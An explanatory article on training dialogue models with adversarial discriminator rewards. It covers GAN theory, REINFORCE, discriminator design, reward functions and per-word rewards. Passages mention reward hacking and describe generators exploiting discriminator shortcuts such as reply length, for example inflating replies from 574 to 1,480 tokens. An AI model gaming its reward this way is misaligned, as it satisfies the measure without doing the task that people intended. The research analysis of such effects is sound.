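# Adversarially learned discriminator rewards for dialogue generation

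## Dull replies and the idea of rewarding a model for passing as human

An adversarially learned discriminator reward is a training signal that a dialogue model, called the generator, receives from a second neural network, called the discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier trained on a mix of human replies and the generator's own, and it estimates the probability that a human wrote a given reply. That estimate is the generator's reward, so training makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring replies. The idea came from image generation. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) applied it to open-domain conversation, which has no set task such as booking a flight, in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*.

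The method answered a specific complaint about the dialogue models of the time, which was that they were boring.

### How likelihood training leads to "I don't know"

The standard dialogue model of 2015 and 2016 was an encoder-decoder, also called a sequence-to-sequence model. It consists of recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and keep a running numerical summary of what came before. The encoder reads the conversation so far, and the decoder starts from the encoder's summary and produces the reply one word at a time. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) showed that this design, already used for machine translation, could hold a simple conversation with very few hand-written rules.

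Training such a model means teaching it to predict the next word of human text. Write $x$ for the dialogue history, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the human reply of $T$ words, and $q_\theta$ for the generator's probabilities, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters. Likelihood training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term is small when the model, given the history and the human's earlier words, gives high probability to the word the human used at position $t$. If the history is "what's your name" and the human reply is "I am John", a training step raises the probability of "I" after the question, "am" after "I", and "John" after "I am".

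Vinyals and Le trained their model on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Because the subtitles carry no speaker labels, Vinyals and Le treated each line as a reply to the line before it. The model reached a perplexity of 17 on held-out subtitles, against 28 for an older kind of model that predicts each word from the previous four. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of real text, so lower is better. A value of 17 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. The model did well by the measure it was trained on, but Vinyals and Le warned that next-step prediction does not capture what people try to achieve by talking, which is usually longer term and involves exchanging information.

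Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a four-layer encoder-decoder on 20 million subtitle pairs and listed its candidate replies by average log-probability, where a score closer to zero means a more probable reply. For "what is your name?", the top reply was "I don't know" at −0.91, with "My name is Robert" far down the list at −1.55. For "How old are you?", "I don't know" again came first, at −0.79, while "Twenty-five" scored −1.64.

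Models give dull replies partly because those replies are common in the training data. The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in that training set, which is a lot for one phrase in such varied material. Specific answers also divide the probability among themselves. People who give their age give dozens of different ages, so each age gets only a small share, whereas "I don't know" fits almost any question and gains probability from all of them. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (2018) describes the effect as an averaging out of the replies in the training data.

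The way the model chooses its output makes the problem worse. These systems typically searched for the single most probable reply, either greedily (taking the most probable word at each step) or by beam search (keeping several partial replies and extending the best of them). Suppose a model had learned human habits perfectly, and humans answered some question with "I don't know" 5% of the time and split the rest evenly among a hundred specific answers. A search for the most probable reply would return "I don't know" every time. Drawing replies at random from the model's probabilities would avoid this in principle, but the models were far from perfect, and Li and colleagues noted in 2017 that random draws were sometimes incoherent or ungrammatical.

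The dullness has two causes, the training objective and the search, and either can be changed. In 2015 Li and colleagues changed the search but kept the likelihood-trained model and its objective. They picked replies by mutual information, which scores a reply by its log-probability given the message minus a fraction of its overall log-probability. This lowers the scores of replies that would suit any message. The method raised variety considerably, and the resulting system became the baseline for later comparisons.

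### From hand-written rewards to a trained interrogator

Changing the objective requires a different definition of a good reply. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) wrote one by hand in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, as a weighted sum of three formulas for ease of answering, new information and coherence. Some of their simulated conversations still repeated in loops, because the repetition penalty compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker. They concluded that a manually defined reward cannot cover the crucial aspects of an ideal conversation. Any such formula is also open to reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

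The alternative goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and has to work out which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell. Nobody has to list the properties of good conversation, because the interrogator may use any clue. In 2017, Li and colleagues proposed turning the test into a training objective. A human would be far too slow to make the millions of judgements that training needs, so a classifier takes the interrogator's place.

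A discriminator should penalize dull replies in particular. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey of the field, points out that a system that always deflects with "I don't know" is easy to distinguish from people, most of whom do not answer that way all the time. People do sometimes say "I don't know", so only the frequency of the reply distinguishes the system from them. A classifier that looks at one reply at a time can still pick up on this frequency, as the following mathematics shows.

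### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the game for images and other continuous data in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, who push each other to improve until nobody can tell the counterfeits from real money.

In dialogue terms, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a human gives reply $y$ to history $x$, let $q(y \mid x)$ be the generator's probability of the same reply, and let $D(x,y)$ be the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the reply is human. The discriminator's objective is to maximise

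$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x,y)\big)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, over human replies in the first term and over generated replies in the second. The first term is highest when human replies score near 1, and the second is highest when generated replies score near 0. This is the ordinary objective for a two-class classifier trained on equal numbers of examples from each class.

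The generator is trained to do the opposite and minimise the same quantity. Only the second term depends on the generator, so it has to make $\log(1 - D)$ low by producing replies that the discriminator scores as human. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects nearly everything, $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat and gives the generator little to learn from. They therefore suggested maximising $\log D$ instead, which has the same fixed point but a much stronger gradient early in training.

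What does the best possible discriminator look like for a given generator? Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) sets the question as an exercise, with the hint that one should imagine choosing the value of $D$ separately for every input. A particular reply $y$ then contributes

$$p \log D + q \log (1 - D)$$

to the discriminator's objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p/D = q/(1-D)$, and hence

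$$D^*(x,y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x) + q(y \mid x)}.$$

Under this formula, a reply's score depends on how often people and the generator each use it. Suppose people answer some question with "I don't know" 2% of the time and the generator does so 40% of the time. The ideal score for that reply is 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05. If people say "twenty-five" 1% of the time and the generator says it only 0.1% of the time, that reply scores 0.01/0.011, or about 0.91, even though people say it less often than "I don't know". The score therefore measures whether the generator overuses or underuses a reply relative to people, and is not a fixed measure of the reply's quality. If the generator stopped saying "I don't know" altogether, the ideal score for the phrase would climb towards 1. This also means that a discriminator goes out of date as the generator changes.

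The game is at equilibrium when $q = p$ for every reply. The ideal discriminator then gives every reply a score of one half and can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only optimum. With the ideal discriminator, the generator's objective equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p$ and $q$, which measures the distance between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

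The proof assumes a discriminator that can represent any function, and enough data to fit it. Real networks satisfy neither condition. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which restates the game, the ideal analysis then no longer holds, and training may cycle without settling. Training may also end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of reply although human replies vary widely. This is an awkward weakness in a method meant to cure monotony. Goodfellow and colleagues had already encountered mode collapse in 2014, and they traced it to training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator.

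### Why words block the gradient, and how policy gradient gets round it

Neural networks learn by following gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to a parameter shows which way, and by how much, to adjust that parameter to raise the score. With images, the gradient can pass through both networks because the generator turns random noise into pixel values by a smooth calculation, and the discriminator turns those pixel values into a score by another. The training procedure can therefore calculate how the score would change if a pixel were slightly brighter, and use the result to adjust the generator's parameters.

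A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, as the brightness of an image can. The generator computes a smooth set of probabilities over its vocabulary, but then it draws one word, and the discriminator receives only that word. Word number 4,012 in the vocabulary might be "doctor" and word number 4,013 "doorway", with nothing in between. A tiny change in the generator's parameters usually leaves the drawn word unchanged and occasionally changes it to another, so the chain of derivatives from the discriminator back to the generator breaks at the draw.

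Policy gradient, a family of methods from reinforcement learning, avoids the broken link by never differentiating the discriminator at all. It treats the generator as a policy, a rule for choosing actions at random with certain probabilities, and each word as an action. The aim is to maximise the average reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} q_\theta(y \mid x)\, D(x,y).$$

During a generator update the discriminator stays fixed, so $D(x,y)$ is just a number attached to each possible reply. The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probabilities $q_\theta$, and those are smooth. Since the gradient of $q_\theta$ equals $q_\theta$ times the gradient of $\log q_\theta$, the gradient of $J$ is the average, over replies drawn from the generator, of $D(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y \mid x)$. One can estimate an average from samples, even from a single one. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams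 published in 1992 and which is the simplest form of policy gradient. With a baseline added, as in the 2017 system, the estimate reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \big[D(x,y) - b(x)\big]\; \nabla_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the dialogue history, $y$ is a reply of $T$ words drawn from the generator, and $y_t$ is its word at position $t$. $D(x,y)$ is the discriminator's score for the reply, and $b(x)$ is the baseline, a prediction of the generator's usual reward for this history. $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters. The sum on the right is the log-probability of the whole reply. Likelihood training uses the same expression with the opposite sign, but here the words come from the generator, and the bracket in front determines whether training makes them more or less likely.

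The baseline is subtracted because the discriminator's score is never negative. Without it, a reply that scores only 0.05 would still become slightly more probable whenever the generator drew it, and only the stronger push for better replies would correct this over many samples. If the generator usually scores 0.2 on this history, subtracting that baseline turns the 0.05 into −0.15, and the update immediately makes the reply less probable. A reply that scores 0.6 gets a push of +0.4. The subtraction reduces the variance, the amount by which single estimates scatter around the true gradient, without changing their average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all replies sum to one, which makes the average of $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta$ zero, and multiplying it by any number that does not depend on the drawn reply leaves it at zero. Li and colleagues computed their baseline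 with another small network that reads the history and learns to predict the reward.

### From SeqGAN to the dialogue system of 2017

In *SeqGAN*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) combined a discriminator like the one in Goodfellow's game with REINFORCE, which let them use the discriminator's score to train a generator of discrete sequences. They also had a second objection to likelihood training, called exposure bias. During training, the model always continues from words that a human wrote, but in use it continues from its own, so an early mistake can put it in a situation that did not occur in training, and further mistakes can accumulate. Rewarding complete sequences that the model itself has written avoids this mismatch. To score a partial sequence, SeqGAN samples several completions (rollouts) and averages their scores.

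Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data generated by a randomly initialised network. Because they knew this source exactly, they could measure how probable the generator's output was under it. SeqGAN averaged a negative log-likelihood of 8.74, against 9.04 for likelihood training (lower is better). However, a generator that endlessly repeated the source's most probable sequence would do very well on this measure. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether poems were written by humans. The experts accepted real poems as human 60% of the time, SeqGAN's 54% and the likelihood-trained model's 42%.

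SeqGAN generated poems and speeches without a prompt, but a dialogue model has to respond to what was said, so Li and colleagues gave both networks the conversation as input. Their generator was an encoder-decoder that read the two preceding utterances. Their discriminator judged the history and the reply together, so a fluent reply that didn't fit the conversation could still receive a low score. They kept the reinforcement-learning setup from their 2016 system but replaced its three reward formulas with the discriminator's score. Human judges preferred the new system's replies to those of the mutual-information baseline.

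1. Train the generator by likelihood on film subtitles, so that it begins with plausible replies.
2. Train the discriminator to separate human replies from replies that this generator produces.
3. Take a history and its human reply from the data, draw a reply from the generator for the same history, and update the discriminator with the human reply as a positive example and the generated one as a negative. Do this five times.
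4. Take another history, draw a reply from the generator, score it with the discriminator, and update the generator by policy gradient.
5. Update the generator once more, this time by likelihood on the human reply to that history.
6. Return to step 3.

The first step matters because REINFORCE can only strengthen replies that the generator samples, and a generator starting from random parameters would almost never produce a sensible sentence. Step 5, which this literature calls teacher forcing, exposes the generator to human replies throughout training. Li and colleagues added it because training broke down without it.

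## Building the discriminator and choosing what it sees

The discriminator in the 2017 system of Li and colleagues is a recurrent network with two levels. At the lower level, an LSTM (a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences) reads each utterance word by word and condenses it into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A second LSTM reads these vectors in order, two for the preceding utterances and one for the reply, and condenses them into one vector for the whole exchange. A final layer converts that vector into two probabilities that sum to one, for "human" and "machine". The probability of "human" is the score $D(x,y)$.

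This design is usually called a hierarchical encoder. It preserves the boundaries between utterances, so the upper network can compare the whole reply with what came before it. The gain over simpler designs seems modest. Li and colleagues tested several designs as evaluators on tasks where they knew the right answer in advance. The hierarchical network had an average error of 0.193, compared with 0.209 for a network that simply joined the utterance vectors end to end and 0.232 for a linear classifier working from individual words.

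They limited the history to two utterances because longer histories barely improved their encoder-decoder models. A discriminator might benefit more than these generators from a longer history. If it sees only two utterances and the reply, it cannot detect that the reply contradicts something the system said ten turns earlier.

### The machine examples used in pretraining

Li and colleagues pretrained the discriminator on OpenSubtitles, the same film subtitles they used to pretrain the generator. To get machine examples, they ran the likelihood-trained generator on part of that data. Half of the examples came from beam search, reranked by mutual information, and half from sampling words according to the generator's probabilities.

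They gave no reason for the mix, but their test results suggest one. A separately trained classifier was wrong 7.3% of the time when the machine replies came from search with reranking, and 37.2% of the time when they were drawn at random. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Searched replies are fluent but alike, and a classifier soon learns the pattern. Random draws are about as varied as human replies, and some are nonsense. One reply to a line about doctors testing someone called Sammy began "objects pick objects up objects". A discriminator trained only on searched replies would rarely see anything like this, so its score for such a reply could be almost anything.

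A discriminator trained only on random draws would have the opposite gap. Suppose people give some stock reply 2% of the time, the generator draws it 4% of the time, and search returns it 60% of the time. If all the machine examples are random draws, the ideal score for the stock reply is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.04), or about 0.33. With the half-and-half mix, the reply makes up 32% of the machine examples, the average of 4% and 60%, and its ideal score falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.32), or about 0.06. The mix makes the pretrained discriminator give much lower scores to the replies that search overuses. This effect probably fades once adversarial training begins, because all the new machine examples are then random draws.

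### Classifying one reply or ranking several

A two-way classifier scores each reply on its own. Alternatively, the discriminator can receive several replies to the same history and learn to pick out the human one. *GLARE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this with transcripts of 2,207 meetings. Its generator receives the opening of a transcript and a question about an item under discussion, and writes the whole continuation, with all the speakers' turns, in one pass.

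Their discriminator is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number at the end of the continuation. For each prompt it computes a score $s^+$ for the continuation that really followed and scores $s_1, \dots, s_{K-1}$ for continuations sampled from the current generator. Training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{s_i}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct choice among the $K$ candidates. If the human continuation scores 2 and three machine continuations score 1, 0 and 0, the fraction is about 0.61. A training step raises the human score and lowers the machine scores, and the score of 1 falls the most.

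Adding ten to all four scores would leave the fraction unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. A continuation that scores 5 in one meeting is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 in another. Huang and colleagues warn against treating the score as a calibrated measure of quality that holds for any generator.

In the ideal case, ranking and classification learn nearly the same thing. When one candidate comes from people and the rest from the generator, the probability that a given candidate $y$ is the human one is proportional to $p(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$. The best possible ranking score is therefore

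$$s^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the history. The ideal two-way classifier satisfies $D^*/(1-D^*) = p/q$, so the logarithm of its odds is the same expression without $c(x)$. The unknown offset is harmless in a policy gradient whose baseline is fitted to each history, because the baseline absorbs it.

In practice, ranking always compares the human reply with several machine replies to the same history at once. The 2017 system also trains on replies to the same history, but only one pair at a time.

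Huang and colleagues asked three evaluators to compare continuations on 50 test cases for each pair of systems. The evaluators preferred GLARE to the likelihood-trained model it started from in 62% of judgements on usefulness and 69% on human-likeness. They preferred it to the real continuations in 28% and 17% of judgements, respectively. The evaluators also saw a short summary of how the meeting had really gone and were told to favour the continuation that fitted it better, so the human-likeness figures partly measure agreement with the actual outcome. The results support discriminator rewards for this task, but they leave open whether ranking works better than classification, because none of the competing systems used a two-way discriminator.

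### Giving the discriminator other human replies for comparison

A discriminator that receives only a history and a reply can judge the reply only from what it learned in training. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Retrieval-Enhanced Adversarial Training for Neural Response Generation*, also gave the discriminator two more replies, both written by humans, for comparison. They trained on about 1.9 million replies to 120,000 messages from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service.

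For each message, a search engine finds ten similar stored messages. A ranking model then sorts the replies to those messages by how well they suit the new one, and the top two become the comparison replies. During training, Zhu and colleagues excluded the stored entry for the message itself because it contains the human reply that the discriminator has to judge. If they had included it, the discriminator could have identified the human reply just by finding a match among the comparison replies.

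An LSTM encodes a retrieved reply, and its final state becomes the starting state of the LSTM that encodes the reply being judged, so the resulting vector depends on both texts. The network does this for each of the two retrieved replies and averages the results, then repeats the procedure with the message in place of a retrieved reply. A small final network turns the combined vectors into the probability that a human wrote the reply being judged.

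With the retrieved replies, the discriminator's accuracy rose from 94.01% to 95.72%, cutting errors by more than a quarter. Zhu and colleagues tested both discriminators on replies from a well-trained generator, because accuracy on a fixed set of poor replies would have been nearly 100%.

They also varied which network could see the retrieved replies, and measured the variety of the generator's output:

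| Retrieved replies available to | Distinct word pairs, divided by total words | Replies that do not occur in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither network | 0.124 | 59.0% |
| Discriminator only | 0.158 | 77.5% |
| Generator only | 0.200 | 79.2% |
| Both networks | 0.236 | 84.2% |

Showing the replies only to the discriminator improved variety, but the generator gained more from seeing them directly because it could reuse their content. The last column also suggests that the generator did not earn its reward by copying whole human replies.

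Varied replies are not necessarily good ones, however. A plain retrieval system, which returns the best-matching stored reply, reached 0.428 on distinct word pairs, but five annotators gave it only 0.63 out of 2 for appropriateness. The full system scored 1.10 for appropriateness, against 0.98 for adversarial training without retrieval, and 0.88 against 0.77 for informativeness. Zhu and colleagues did not report ratings for the version in which only the discriminator saw the retrieved replies, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the better discriminator.

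### Shortcuts

The discriminator's training objective favours any feature that separates human replies from generated ones, even if it has nothing to do with good conversation. Routine data cleaning can create such a feature. Li and colleagues removed training examples with replies shorter than five words, which improved their generator. Unless the same threshold applies to the generated replies, a discriminator trained on data filtered this way can correctly label every four-word reply as machine-made.

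The other speaker's turns can also reveal whether a conversation is real or simulated. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to play the human user of an AI assistant. It hid the assistant's turns from the discriminator because differences in assistant style made the simulated conversations perfectly recognisable. Length is probably the most common shortcut. In *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a discriminator trained on the full text of stories relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short during training. Training was steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of the stories instead.

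Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a discriminator in which such a shortcut is easy to see. Its only inputs are eight named features: another language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions, and length. The score comes from a weighted sum of these features, their squares and their products, so anyone can read the weights. The examples to imitate came from the language model GPT-5.1, so this discriminator separates one model's replies from another's. Length had a positive weight in both the discriminator for replies to adults (+2.57) and the one for replies to children (+3.75). The squared-length weights were also positive, so these terms don't penalize a reply for being too long, although other terms also affect the score. When Wiliński and colleagues trained a generator against a fixed version of this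 discriminator, the average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the examples it was supposed to imitate averaged 532.

A neural network that reads raw text has no such weights to inspect, but we can still measure how closely its score correlates with length. In a simpler discriminator that used only length and topics, Wiliński and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 and 0.92 on held-out replies for the two audiences. Other surface patterns can be checked too. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, lists simple patterns and gives each an odds ratio, which measures how strongly the pattern is associated with a label. In one collection of replies labelled "chosen" or "rejected", the odds ratio for "rejected" was 6.39 for replies longer than 300 words and 6.11 for replies with more than three bullet points. For a dialogue discriminator,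 the labels would be "human" and "machine".

A high odds ratio shows only that the discriminator could use the pattern as a shortcut. To test whether it does, one can change the pattern without changing the content and rescore the reply. If removing the bullet points from a machine reply raises its score from 0.1 to 0.7, the discriminator has been relying on the formatting.

The simplest remedy is to hide length from the discriminator. Wiliński and colleagues repeated their training without length and had a language model compare the trained model's replies with the original model's. With a fixed discriminator, the trained model won 83.7% of the decided comparisons without length and 58.1% with it. With a discriminator refitted during training, it won 84.6% without length and 85.8% with it. The comparisons with and without length were run in separate batches, so small differences mean little,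 but hiding length clearly helped with the fixed discriminator and did no visible harm with the refitted one.

Removing an input from the discriminator limits what the generator can learn from the reward. A discriminator without access to length cannot directly steer replies towards human length. Gul's discriminator does not receive the assistant's turns, so it cannot assess whether the user's message makes sense as an answer to the assistant. Removing an input therefore makes sense when the difference it reveals is an accident of data collection, but not when the generator ought to learn from that difference.

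### Checks before the score becomes a reward

The test data should come from conversations the discriminator has never seen, so Huang and colleagues put all the material from each meeting in either the training set or the test set. The machine replies should come from the current generator, because near-perfect accuracy on old, weak replies is not very informative. Human and machine replies should go through the same tokenisation, length limits and clean-up.

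Moving human replies into unrelated conversations is a useful test of whether the discriminator uses the history. If the replies' scores do not fall, it is scoring the reply alone. Li and colleagues included mismatched replies in their reliability tests for evaluators.

Another useful control is to have the same model write both sets of replies. In one experiment, Wiliński and colleagues' discriminators had to separate the GPT-5.1 examples from replies by a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. They scored a randomly chosen example above a randomly chosen reply 87.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions used for the examples and one with neutral instructions, the figure fell to 67.6%. Much of the original separation may therefore have reflected which model wrote the reply, which would do little to help a generator learn the intended behaviour.

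Finally, the discriminator has to rank the generator's own replies sensibly, because policy gradient works by comparing them. A discriminator could separate human from machine replies perfectly and still order the machine replies at random. Wiliński and colleagues tested this by sampling 16 replies to each prompt and comparing the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. A language model judge preferred the highest-scoring reply in 58.2% of decided cases, a modest advantage given how well the discriminator separated human from machine replies. They suggest that the 16 replies were often too similar for the choice to matter much. The test needs no generator training, so it takes little computing to check whether higher scores go with better replies before starting reinforcement learning.

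## Turning the discriminator's score into a reward for each word

Li and colleagues' 2017 system used the discriminator's score $D$ as the reward without transforming it. Its simplest version gave every word of a reply the same reward. Later systems changed one or both of these choices.

### Choosing the reward function

Any reward function that increases with the discriminator's score favours replies that pass as human. The common ones differ in how much more they reward a slightly less bad reply than a bad one.

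| Reward | $D = 0.01$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| $\log D$ | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| Log-odds, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Threshold: 1 if $D \geq 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the discriminator is almost always right, as it often is early in training, and gives two generated replies scores of 0.001 and 0.01. With $D$ or $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, the replies differ by only about 0.009. With $\log D$ or the log-odds they differ by 2.3, because the difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the scores, here ten to one. The threshold gives both replies 0, so the generator learns nothing from them. If the generator is fooling the discriminator and the scores are 0.99 and 0.999, then $-\log(1-D)$ and the log-odds separate the replies by 2.3, while $D$ and $\log D$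 barely separate them.

A bigger gap is useful only if the discriminator has ranked the two replies correctly. Its training does little to make the difference between 0.001 and 0.01 accurate, since both scores confidently classify a reply as machine-written. A logarithm magnifies any error in that difference along with the signal. It also has no lower limit, so a single reply with a score of one in a million receives −13.8 under $\log D$ and can dominate a training step.

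### Normalising within a group

Many recent systems sample several replies to the same history and compare them with each other, which makes a separate baseline network unnecessary. The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It replaces each reward $r_i$ with an advantage, for which *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) gives the formula

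$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

If four replies score 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.010, and $D$ is the reward, the average is 0.004 and the standard deviation is about 0.0041, so the advantages are −0.73, −0.49, −0.24 and +1.47. Scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.50 would give the same advantages. Normalising therefore amplifies the tiny differences that remain when the discriminator dominates, but it also amplifies meaningless ones. If all four replies are equally bad and their scores differ by chance, the update is as strong as if one of them were really better.

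The choice of function still matters after normalising. With $\log D$, the same four replies get −1.06, −0.34, +0.08 and +1.32, so training slightly encourages the third reply instead of discouraging it. Normalising also does not help a threshold reward when every reply falls below the threshold, because the rewards are then all equal. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), which applies GRPO to whole conversations, gives groups with equal rewards zero advantage.

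Damani and colleagues used $D$ as the reward in groups of eight but did not divide by the standard deviation. The four advantages above would then be −0.003, −0.002, −0.001 and +0.006. This avoids inflating noise, but the discriminator has to output intermediate probabilities often enough to produce real differences in score.

### Rewards that change the length of a reply

The sign of the reward matters if the generator receives a reward at every word and training adds these rewards up, but not if the discriminator gives one score per reply and training subtracts a baseline. Suppose the discriminator scores every word 0.5. Under $-\log(1-D)$, a five-word reply totals 3.5 and a twenty-word reply 13.9, so training favors longer replies. Under $\log D$, the totals are −3.5 and −13.9, so training favors shorter ones. Under the log-odds, both totals are zero. A baseline cannot correct the bias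 because at each point it subtracts the same amount from stopping as from continuing.

The evidence for this effect comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy demonstrated behaviour by fooling a discriminator. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes $-\log(1-D)$ as an implicit bonus for survival and $\log D$ as a penalty on every step. The log-odds can have either sign, but they are mostly negative at the start, when the discriminator easily recognises the untrained program. Programs then often learn to finish early to avoid further penalties.

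*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) measured the effect in simulated tasks. With always-positive rewards, the program ran until the time limit in every task and never learned the task. Always-negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end the run. When there were other ways to end it, the program used them, and its success rate fell. According to *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021), even a constant reward can beat these functions in an environment that suits it. None of these tasks involved conversation, but a dialogue generator also chooses when to stop.

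### What the generator moves towards when the reward is D

With an ideal discriminator, one can work out which generator would earn the most. A reply that people give with probability $p$ and the generator with probability $q$ then scores $p/(p+q)$, so the generator's average reward is

$$\sum_y q \cdot \frac{p}{p+q} = \sum_y \frac{pq}{p+q}.$$

In their analysis of reward functions, Damani and colleagues split each term of this sum in two:

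$$\frac{pq}{p+q} = \frac{p+q}{4} - \frac{(p-q)^2}{4(p+q)}.$$

The human probabilities sum to one over all replies, and so do the generator's, so the first part adds up to one half. This leaves

$$\sum_y \frac{pq}{p+q} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_y \frac{(p-q)^2}{p+q}.$$

The sum on the right is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$ for every reply. The average reward is therefore largest, at one half, when the generator uses every reply as often as people do.

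Suppose people answer a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. A generator that says "yes" 90% of the time receives an average reward of $0.45/1.4 + 0.05/0.6$, or about 0.40. If it matches the human proportions, it receives 0.50. The reward therefore favours varied answers when people's answers vary, even though it has no explicit term for variety.

This argument assumes that the discriminator adjusts to every change in the generator, whereas policy gradient holds $D$ fixed during a generator update. Each reply is therefore weighted by $D$ under policy gradient, but by $D^2$ in the derivative of the sum above. In both cases, as long as the generator gives every reply some probability, it stops changing only when all replies have the same score, which means $q = p$.

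Damani and colleagues also worked out which distances correspond to other reward functions. The log-odds correspond to the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes a generator for replies that people almost never give. With $D$ as the reward, such a reply gets close to 0, the lowest possible reward. The function $-\log(1-D)$ corresponds to one of the two halves of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also considered the square root of the odds, $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$, which pushes the generator harder towards replies it produces too rarely. If people use a reply 99 times as often as the generator does, its reward is 9.9 under this function and 0.99 under $D$, but such large rewards make the gradient estimates noisier.

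They chose $D$ because it is the only one of the four that is always positive and has an upper limit. Being positive matters because their system multiplies the discriminator's reward by a check for correctness, so a negative reward would penalise correct answers. In a system without such a check, the main advantage of $D$ is its limited range.

At equilibrium every reply scores one half, so a fully trained discriminator no longer says anything about which replies are good. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward that lasts. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* describes a discriminator of the form

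$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + q},$$

in which the network learns only $f$ and the generator supplies $q$. The ideal score is $p/(p+q)$, so the best $f$ is $\log p$, which stays the same when the generator changes. Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018), in *Dialogue Generation*, brought this approach to conversation because the reward from a poor discriminator can be sparse and unstable, and can lead the generator to produce nonsense. They reported more high-quality replies than earlier systems produced.

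### Why one score for a whole reply is crude

Li and colleagues illustrated the problem with the history "what's your name". The human reply is "I am John" and the generator samples "I don't know". The discriminator gives the whole reply a low score, so REINFORCE makes all three words less probable. But "I" is a good first word, and the human reply also starts with it. A fairer reward would be neutral for "I" and negative for "don't" and "know".

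This does not bias training in the long run. The generator will sometimes draw "I am John", and "I" will earn credit, so over enough samples the word receives the average reward of the replies that begin with it. But this can take a great many samples. *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation* (Tuan and Lee, 2018) makes the same point with "I'm John" and "I'm sorry". The shared opening receives opposite feedback from one draw to the next, which makes training unstable.

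### Reward for every generation step

The remedy Li and colleagues proposed is reward for every generation step, or REGS. It gives each word its own reward $R_t$ and its own baseline $b_t$, so that the gradient estimate becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[R_t - b_t\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each word is weighted by its own reward alone, without adding the rewards of later words, so the length effect described above does not arise in the same way. Finding $R_t$ is difficult because an ordinary discriminator has learned to score only complete replies. Li and colleagues tried two solutions.

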